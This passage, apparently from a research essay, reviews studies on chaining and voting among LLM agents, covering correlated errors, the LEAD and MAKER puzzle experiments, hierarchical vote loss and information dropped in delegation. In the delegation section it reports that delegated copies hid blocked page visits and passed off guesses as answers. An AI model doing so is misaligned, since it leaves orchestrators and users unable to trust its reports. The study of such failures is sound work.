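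*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used a related method to calculate MD5, a standard code used as a fingerprint for a file. One copy of gpt-oss-120b directed 196 calculations in a row, each depending on earlier results. Three fresh copies did each calculation and voted on the answer by majority, with extra votes to break ties. These copies rarely failed, and the system could compute the code without a calculator. When a copy did make a mistake, it typically added correctly and then subtracted the wrong multiple of 2^32.

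*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), another proposal for splitting up tasks and voting on each part, assumes that separate calls to a model err independently because they use different random seeds. A different seed can change which answer a copy gives, but it doesn't change how likely each answer is. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, most of its copies will give that answer, whatever their seeds.

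### Checkers Jumping

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this problem in the puzzle Checkers Jumping. A single row holds n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two colours. Checkers can only move forward into the empty cell, either by sliding from the cell next to it or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even 17 checkers per side require only 323.

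As in MAKER, each call received the current position and a correct strategy, and returned one move and the new position. Voting continued until one answer led by three votes. For most models, making one move per call worked better than making several. But with o4-mini, the success rate fell from 76% at 11 checkers per side to zero at 13.

The failures came from a few hard steps on which the models were wrong more than half the time and mostly gave the same wrong answer. More votes couldn't correct these steps, because the wrong answer was the most common one. On most steps the models were almost always right. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step.

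The length of the chain did not predict success well. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle 20% of the time with 13 checkers per side, 100% with 14, 0% with 15, 96% with 16 and 0% with 17. A constant error rate can't produce this pattern. Success depended on whether a puzzle of a given size contained a position that the model reliably got wrong.

The copies usually chose the right move but miswrote the board. When another red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often left one out, so its board was too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker to a long row of blue ones. Pushkin and Abbé confirmed the cause by testing the two parts of a step separately. With 32 votes per step, models that were told the move and only had to write the new board did about as badly as models that had to do both.

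Language models have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. Disks in Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes them easier to track. Pushkin and Abbé suspected that numbering the checkers, or the cells of the board, would prevent many of the errors, but they left this for later work. If they are right, a small change to the notes that agents pass along could prevent more errors than any number of extra votes.

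The comparison also left out MAKER's filter. A filter that counted the checkers would catch a board that is one checker short, but not a wrong board with the right number of checkers. If 90% of answers on a hard step had the wrong number of checkers and the rest were right, the system would need ten attempts on average to get an answer that passed the filter, and every answer that passed would be right. Pushkin and Abbé considered it unclear how many systematic errors such a filter could catch. Their experiment therefore shows that voting alone can fail badly on an easy task, but not that the complete MAKER system would have failed on it.

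### Looking several moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbé's solution, LEAD, gives the model slightly more information on doubtful steps. LEAD first collects as many separate answers as there are checkers on one side, and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model predicts the next eight moves twice, once from the current position and once from the position before it. LEAD extracts the current step's answer from each prediction and repeats the process until one answer leads by three votes.

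A prediction that starts one move back must begin with the move the system has already made. If it doesn't, the system discards it and requests another.

This helps partly because a model that writes out several future moves may notice a contradiction and correct itself. The different starting point also matters. On its hardest step with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The 26% of predictions that failed from one move earlier had apparently gone wrong on their first move, so the matching rule would have discarded nearly all of them.

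Pushkin and Abbé ran most of the tests 50 times:

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Success with voting | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
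| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

LEAD worked in every case where voting never succeeded, but did worse than voting in one easier case. To find out which parts mattered, Pushkin and Abbé removed them one at a time. For o4-mini with 13 checkers per side, success fell from 76% to 52% without the matching rule, to 28% without looking further ahead than necessary, and to zero when all predictions started from the current position.

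In the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, a model's first answers (17 for GPT-5.2, 16 for Qwen3) were often all wrong in the same way. LEAD accepted these unanimous answers without looking ahead and almost never solved the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70 to get the success rates in the table. More answers help because a single different one is enough to show that the step is doubtful, even though it would lose a vote. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 answers will all be that wrong answer 42% of the time, but 70 will all be that answer less than 3% of the time.

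This protection takes a lot of computing. With o4-mini and 13 checkers per side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers per side, it used 43.5 million tokens on a puzzle of 323 moves, about 21 times as many as voting. LEAD also can't undo a move it has accepted. If that move is wrong, the matching rule discards even predictions that start one move earlier and get that move right.

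Pushkin and Abbé noticed that different models had trouble with mostly different steps, and suggested that combining several models might avoid many of the failures. Combining models has limits, since *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) identified 141 situations in which 14 different systems all understood the facts but chose the wrong action.

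## How often copies fail together

Voting can't remove errors that most copies make at once. Suppose again that each copy in a million-step chain errs once in 1,000 steps, and that one error in 100 has a cause that affects every copy. However many copies vote, each step keeps a failure rate of one in 100,000, so the chain almost certainly fails. Its chances depend on how many of the errors are shared:

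| Share of errors that affect all copies | Shared failures per million steps | Chance that they ruin the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | practically certain |
| 1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

Anchan and Sen use the same simple model for parallel samples, in which the remaining failure rate is ε times the shared fraction. Making each copy more reliable therefore lowers this rate, but adding more copies doesn't. If ε is one in a million, a shared fraction of 1% would leave only one failure in 100 million steps.

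### The floor under a majority vote

Shared causes are usually less clear-cut than this. A confusing step might raise every copy's error rate to 30% or 70% without making all of them fail. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula that covers all such cases. Let S stand for everything the voters have in common on a step, and let p(S) be the chance that any one of them is right in those circumstances. Once S is fixed, the remaining errors are independent. As the number of voters grows, the share who are right therefore approaches p(S). The majority ends up right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. With very many voters, a yes-or-no vote is wrong with probability

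P(p(S) < ½).

For copies of one model with the same prompt, S is the step. The floor is then the share of steps on which the model is wrong more often than right, like the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. If a step has more than two possible answers, the right answer only has to be the most common one.

A popular way to summarise shared errors is the effective number of voters. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one vote and ρ the correlation between any two. Adding up n votes adds n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

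σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

If the votes were independent, a committee of m would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when m is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For n voters whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent voters approaches 1/ρ as n grows but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. At 0.5, a committee of any size is equivalent to at most two.

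The effective number of voters measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. Suppose copies err 10% of the time on each of two tasks. In the first, they have an error rate of 40% on a quarter of the steps and never err on the rest. In the second, they always fail on one step in 28 and fail one time in 15 on the others. The correlation is one third in both tasks, so the effective number never exceeds three, however large the committee. But a large enough committee would get every step of the first task right, while on the second it would still fail on the 3.6% of steps where every copy fails.

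The average correlation is also misleading in the opening example. It is only about 0.01, which allows up to 100 effective voters, and 100 truly independent voters, each with an error rate of 0.1%, would almost never choose a wrong answer. Yet the vote still fails on at least one step in 100,000, because every copy fails on those steps. On a deep chain, these rare shared failures matter much more than the average correlation.

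### Copies of one model

Most delegation schemes use copies of one person or one model, so the most relevant measurements are those on copies, which are also the most discouraging. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. Each model judged every item once with no randomness and three times with some.

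Li and Hai estimated a "latent" correlation, which assumes that each vote depends on a hidden score partly shared by all voters. It is usually higher than the ordinary correlation, which is calculated directly from whether each answer was right or wrong. For repeated votes by the same model, the latent correlation had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A vote of three copies was hardly more accurate than a single copy.

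Other tests gave similar results. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), several models answered 77 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a vote of five scored the same as the first answer, because the models repeated their few mistakes every time. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4% on questions about videos, below the 78.5% of an ordinary single run. The runs shared misreadings, such as counting one object twice when it appeared in two shots.

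Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies and compared how often at least one copy was right with how often the team's vote was right. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54% of the problems. Voting was barely more accurate than a single copy. The theory predicted this because a large vote returns the model's most common answer, and its predictions were off by no more than half a percentage point on average. Most of these models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which kept their scores low.

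When copies reason before answering, their wrong answers seem more likely to match, which makes errors harder to outvote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew 74,944 samples from models with their reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. MAKER was lucky that the wrong copies split their votes on its hardest step, and such splits are less likely when wrong answers match more often.

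### Different models

Different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but still far too many for a deep chain. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A mistake in the answer key would look like a failure of every model, so the true rate could be somewhat lower. At a rate of 5.2%, no vote or other rule that picks one of the models' answers could score above 94.8%.

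The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%. Chen showed that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail, for much the same reason that the effective number of voters can't determine the floor.

The question format also affected how often all the models failed together. Chen found no multiple-choice science question, out of 130, that every model got wrong. Without the options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 such questions. A model that doesn't know the answer can still pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models share gaps in knowledge, and agents in a delegation scheme seldom get a list of options.

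A majority vote on multiple-choice questions can still do worse than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote beat the average model, which scored about 75%, so part of the shortfall against the best model came from giving weak models equal votes.

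Faults in the questions caused some shared failures. There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. One asked about a resolution that was missing from the prompt and another was ambiguous, so a better committee wouldn't have helped with either.

In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and people often disagreed, so some of these errors are matters of judgement. But human panels were equivalent to between four and six independent voters by the same measure, so ambiguous items don't fully explain why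 the models' errors were correlated.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, half a percentage point more than the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the vote could have reached about 91%. All three models read the same search results, so when the search missed the crucial article, they all reached the same wrong conclusion.

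Accuracy fell to 76% when the models discussed their answers, which could be a problem for Christiano's groups, whose members talk before they vote. Kota blamed persuasive but wrong arguments. However, the models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so most of the drop must have come from the answers they gave before the discussion.

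### When the vote itself fails

Even independent agents can't make up for an unreliable vote. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, published in November, call the rule that combines the answers a single point of failure. If the voter fails with probability θ, and too many agents fail with probability Φ, the whole system fails with probability

θ + (1 − θ)Φ.

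A step with a single voter fails at least as often as that voter does. If each voter fails once in a million times, a million-step chain fails at least 63% of the time, even with perfect agents. Lyons and Vanderkulk avoided this limit by giving each of their three copies its own voter.

In a small test, three models read archived web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for nine substances, ten times each. The system kept every code that a majority reported. On the seven substances with more than one code, the best model never failed, the second-best failed in 7 of 69 runs and the third in 30 of 70. The vote failed once in 70 runs, when one model's service was down. Its rule for missing answers then required the other two models to agree on every code, and one of them had left a code out. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a voter with a 5% failure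 rate would largely cancel the system's advantage over the second-best model.

MAKER's voter is an ordinary program that compares short lists, so it should almost never fail. A model that compares open-ended answers would be a much less reliable voter.

### Changing the wording or the model

There is little evidence for varying the wording, as Leake and the MAKER team proposed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompting strategies. Voting among three or five programs gave 43–44% of the improvement expected if errors were independent, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

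Kohli also found about two effective votes with each of three prompts, but all the judges on a panel shared the same prompt, so this doesn't show what would happen if each judge got a different one. A larger change may work better, as LEAD's earlier starting positions did in Checkers Jumping.

Mixing models has better support. Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated samples from one model, but 0.42 across a mixture of equally good models. With three votes each, the mixture was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. Mixing models of unequal quality usually lowered accuracy, because weaker models outvoted the best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that mixed teams didn't beat their strongest member on questions with a right answer.

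For very large committees, Li and Hai's model gives the floor as

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the latent correlation and Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. With members that are right 99.9% of the time, it gives these results for a million-step chain:

| Latent correlation | Average number of wrong votes | Chance that the chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (average for copies) | 370 | practically certain |
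| 0.6 (typical for different model families) | 33 | practically certain |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Mixing families would thus remove about nine tenths of the remaining errors, but the chain would still fail. The last row may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that hidden scores follow a bell curve even in extremely rare cases. In Chen's mathematics test, all the models failed together more than twice as often as a similar assumption predicted. The correlations also come from tasks on which models err often, and might differ on tasks where they err once in 1,000 steps.

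### Adding other checks or asking a person

A check that works differently from the agents can catch errors they all share. Aksu proved that no series of checks on the same evidence can be more accurate than the best possible decision from that evidence, so an extra check has to bring in new information. Anchan and Sen assume in their model, but haven't tested, that a checker's catch rate shrinks in proportion to its dependence on the agent it checks. Under that assumption, a checker that would catch 90% of unrelated errors catches only 45% if the dependence is one half.

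The check also needs a veto that sends the step back, because a single vote may not change the result. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one vote in a panel can change the result only if the other votes are almost evenly split. If three copies are all wrong, replacing one with a perfect check still leaves a two-to-one majority for the wrong answer. In the opening example, a veto that caught 99.9% of shared errors would lower the floor from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million, which would bring the chain's risk from shared errors down to 1%. The next attempt would also have to avoid whatever caused the original error, or the chain would get stuck.

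The last resort is to ask a person when the agents disagree or seem unsure. Kota's three models agreed with high average confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. Kota proposed sending the rest to people. Disagreement alone did not reliably reveal errors, since the models were unanimous on 114 of the 203 questions that the vote got wrong. For small models, Bahuguna tried two ways of predicting from a few samples which questions a vote would get wrong, but neither prevented the harm.

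This remedy also needs many people on a deep chain. Under Kota's rule, a million steps would produce about 530,000 questions for people to answer, and around 10,000 errors would still get through on the other steps. Reliable copies would need less help. If three copies each err independently on one step in 1,000, they disagree on about 3,000 steps in a million, which a team could review. But the team would never see the errors on which all the copies agree. Tunctürk and colleagues also suggest sending disagreements to a reviewer, though they didn't test this, and they point out that the reviewer would sometimes fail too.

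### How rare the measured failures are

No study has measured shared error rates as low as a million-layer chain requires. Most tests use a few hundred or a few thousand questions and find shared failures on several per cent of them. One exception repeats a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. They had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, then ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

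Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed a first round of tests were then run on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if errors were independent. Many programs had the same bug. They needed the smallest circle enclosing three points, but used the circle through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language or the agent software didn't reliably prevent this, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

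Single programs failed on 387 inputs in a million on average, but voting in groups of three still reduced this to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that caused 56% of all the failures. Voting produced no failures in 68% of the possible groups of three, though most of those groups contained at least two programs that never failed on their own.

An average group would make 131 errors in a million-step chain. If a group had no failures in the test, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in a million. At that upper limit, a million-step chain would still almost always fail. MAKER's one flawless run sets a similar limit for Towers of Hanoi. A dependable chain needs a failure rate of one in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take 300 times as many tests as Ron and colleagues ran, on inputs that resemble the steps of the real chain.

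## What is lost when AI agents hand work to one another

The tests of shared errors mostly gave every agent the same complete question. In a working delegation system, one agent writes the question for another and then decides what to do with the reply, and information can get lost in both directions.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, looked for such losses in simple web research. Each task asked for a few unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. A single agent looked up everything itself. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator (the agent in charge) had to send each item to a fresh copy of the same model, which searched the web and returned an answer. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory. These are the average results for four models, including GPT-5 and Claude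 Sonnet 4.5:

| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts newer than the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy when the models might already know the answer, but lowered it by about ten percentage points when they couldn't. The effect varied a lot between models. Forced delegation cut GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures from 89% to 35%, while the small open model Qwen3-30B did better with forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons.

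### How a visible failure becomes silent

Many websites refuse automated visitors. Sites blocked 13% of page visits by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Another 3–5% of visits returned a page with no readable text. After a blocked visit, single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

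When a site blocks a single agent, the error message stays in its context, so it can try another source. Under delegation, only the copy doing the search receives the message. The orchestrator receives only the copy's final answer, and unless the copy mentions the problem, a guess looks the same as a figure from a reliable source. In one run, the orchestrator sent a copy to the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The copy didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

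Stojanovska and colleagues didn't block pages at random, so the affected items may have been harder under delegation anyway. But even on recent facts, delegation trailed single agents by only 9 to 11 points overall, about half the gap when a page was blocked. Unreported failures probably explain part of the difference.

A layer in a deep chain can order a retry only if the failure is reported to it. Suppose each attempt at a step fails visibly 10% of the time and silently once in a million attempts. If one visible failure in 1,000 goes unreported and produces a wrong answer, a million-step chain will contain about 110 silent errors on average instead of one.

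Similar failures occur in other systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies its cases using a 2025 taxonomy from researchers at Berkeley, which groups failures under faulty system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. In one case of inadequate checking, a chain of agents had to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain still produced a confident estimate. In another case, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared.

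Some failures do stay visible. *MASLab* (2025) examined a multi-agent system built on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three tests, more than half of the system's failures were answers in an unreadable format, and the rest were wrong answers.

### Questions that change on the way down

Errors can also enter before the delegate starts work. A user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, and GPT-5 told its copy to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of that name. The copy answered 2015, which is correct for the song. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked its copy about a film. The copy came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and GPT-5 accepted the guess.

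Models add such details because the details often help. In one case, naming the author led a copy to the right book. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for recent ones. It added these details even when it didn't recognise the title.

The song's year doesn't count toward the copy's ε, because the orchestrator made the mistake when it wrote the question. A designer who measures ε only on well-written questions will therefore underestimate how often a chain fails. Extra copies wouldn't have helped, because they would all have looked up the same song. It would have been better to let the copy trace its instructions back to the original request, as the defender of HCH wanted. A copy that could see the user's full list of books would have had reason to doubt that one of them was a song.

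Orchestrators also occasionally reject correct replies. One copy correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator took the year to be 2022 and overruled the copy. Orchestrators challenged only 0.2–0.3% of correct answers, though they ordered the same work again after 6–9% of them.

### Middle layers that discard the count

In a tree with several levels, the agents in the middle have to condense the reports they receive. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates how much this raises the error rate in a very simple case. Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If a single supervisor counts all nine votes, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. If three leads each collect three votes and pass up only their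 group's majority verdict, the error rises to 3.02%.

Suppose nine workers vote in three groups of three, and each group reports only its majority to a supervisor. If two groups vote yes by two to one and the third votes no unanimously, five of the nine workers have voted no, but the supervisor receives two yeses and one no. Taking the majority of the group results gives a different answer from counting all nine votes directly in 54 of the 512 possible vote patterns.

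The loss grows quickly with depth. Extending the calculation to more layers, with groups of three throughout, gives:

| Workers | Layers of voting | Error if the top counts every vote | Error if each layer passes up only its majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 9 | 2 | 1.96% | 3.02% |
| 27 | 3 | 0.023% | 0.27% |
| 81 | 4 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 46,000 |

With 81 workers, 16 wrong votes in the right places can give the hierarchy the wrong verdict, whereas a full count goes wrong only if at least 41 votes are wrong. If each lead passes up the number of yes votes instead of just the majority verdict, the supervisor reaches the same verdict as with a full count. This adds very little communication; for a group of three, the lead sends two bits instead of one.

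Frequent voting still makes sense in a long chain, where each step needs a correct result from the one before. The leads here don't build on their verdicts, so deciding early loses information and gains nothing.

The supervisor can also tell from the count which verdicts were close. In a version of the model where a shared failure misleads most workers in one case in ten, the error is 11.6% without checks. Sending the closest 26% of votes to a reliable verifier cuts it to 7.9%, while checking the same number at random cuts it only to 9.1%. But if the shared failures are severe enough, unanimous votes need checking more than close ones.

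These calculations use hypothetical votes. A real middle layer also has to summarise reasons and evidence, and a summary can leave out far more than the margin of a vote.

### Comparing ways to organise a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Failure rates varied much less. On average, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0% and centrally coordinated agents on 53.7%. The amplification figure on its own did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other measures of coordination.

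The independent agents also didn't vote on an answer. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so their poor results aren't evidence against majority voting.

Omissions, in which agents overlooked something that had already come up, are more relevant to delegation. They occurred at a rate of 24.1% among independent agents and 8.3% with a central coordinator, which could compare the agents' work. But when agents also talked directly to each other, coordination failures such as misread messages rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

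Whether a team helped depended on the task. Central coordination raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. On a Minecraft planning task, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Since teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, the messages between agents left less of it for reasoning.

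In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues treat a single agent's performance as the most important factor. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more agents was unlikely to help. They offer this as a practical rule for choosing a design and don't claim it holds universally. HCH and QACI are meant for questions far beyond any single member, so a test on tasks that one agent handles well is weak evidence about whether they could work. The test does show what can go wrong when agents exchange messages.

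### Texts that pass through many hands

Delegation in a single line is easier to test at greater depth. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, passed documents from 52 professional fields through 20 edits, each in a fresh session. The edits came in pairs that should cancel out, so any difference from the original document was damage. For example, one session split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and another merged them back in date order.

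| Model | Intact after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These were the three best of 19 models, and they have since had several successors. The damage came from a few severe errors, and nothing alerted the next session to them. Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

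The losses slowed over time. If Gemini had kept losing the same proportion with every pair of edits, only 72% of the content would have been intact at the end. One possible reason is that some documents were much more fragile than others and took most of their damage early. Another is that the workflows repeated the same few edits, which can't destroy the same detail twice. Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 ended at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

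In an older experiment with even longer chains, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, the bus in the text had been fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. By the fiftieth round the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth the money went to a small car. Facts survived much better through French than Thai. Less randomness and stricter instructions reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

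Such changes can be systematic. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that models can pull texts towards particular states, such as a certain level of toxicity, so a bias too small to notice in one output may grow over many hand-overs. Comparing each version only with the one before it could miss this drift.

The translation lines had 200 layers and MAKER's line of single moves had over a million, but the trees in these experiments were much shallower. Stojanovska and colleagues used one layer of helpers, as did Kim and colleagues in their centrally coordinated teams, and they tried no more than nine agents. The MAKER team's multiplication test allowed five levels of splitting. Common software doesn't make deep trees especially easy to build. In November 2026, Krishnamaneni and Kurni reviewed the documentation of four popular tools for building agent systems. All four had a ready-made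 way for one agent to supervise others, but developers had to assemble any further layer of leads from other features.

### What a message should carry

Every layer has to pass on an answer, but it can leave out warnings. If each agent passes on a warning 80% of the time, a warning from the bottom layer has only an 11% chance of getting through ten hand-overs, while the answer it concerns always arrives. Messages should therefore include the original request, the sources that failed, any remaining doubts and how any vote was split.

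Asking agents to report problems isn't enough. Stojanovska and colleagues told the copies to list any pages they couldn't open. On recent growth figures, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved alone. The accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%. An orchestrator that learns of a failure still has to find a way around it, and these orchestrators couldn't search the web themselves.

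Passing the orchestrator the full record of every search would preserve the missing information, but it would fill the orchestrator's context with the material that delegation is supposed to keep out. An option that uses less context might be to have ordinary software attach a short list of failed page visits to each reply, since it already records which visits failed. The list would show that a page was blocked, but not that a copy had looked up a song when the user wanted a novel.
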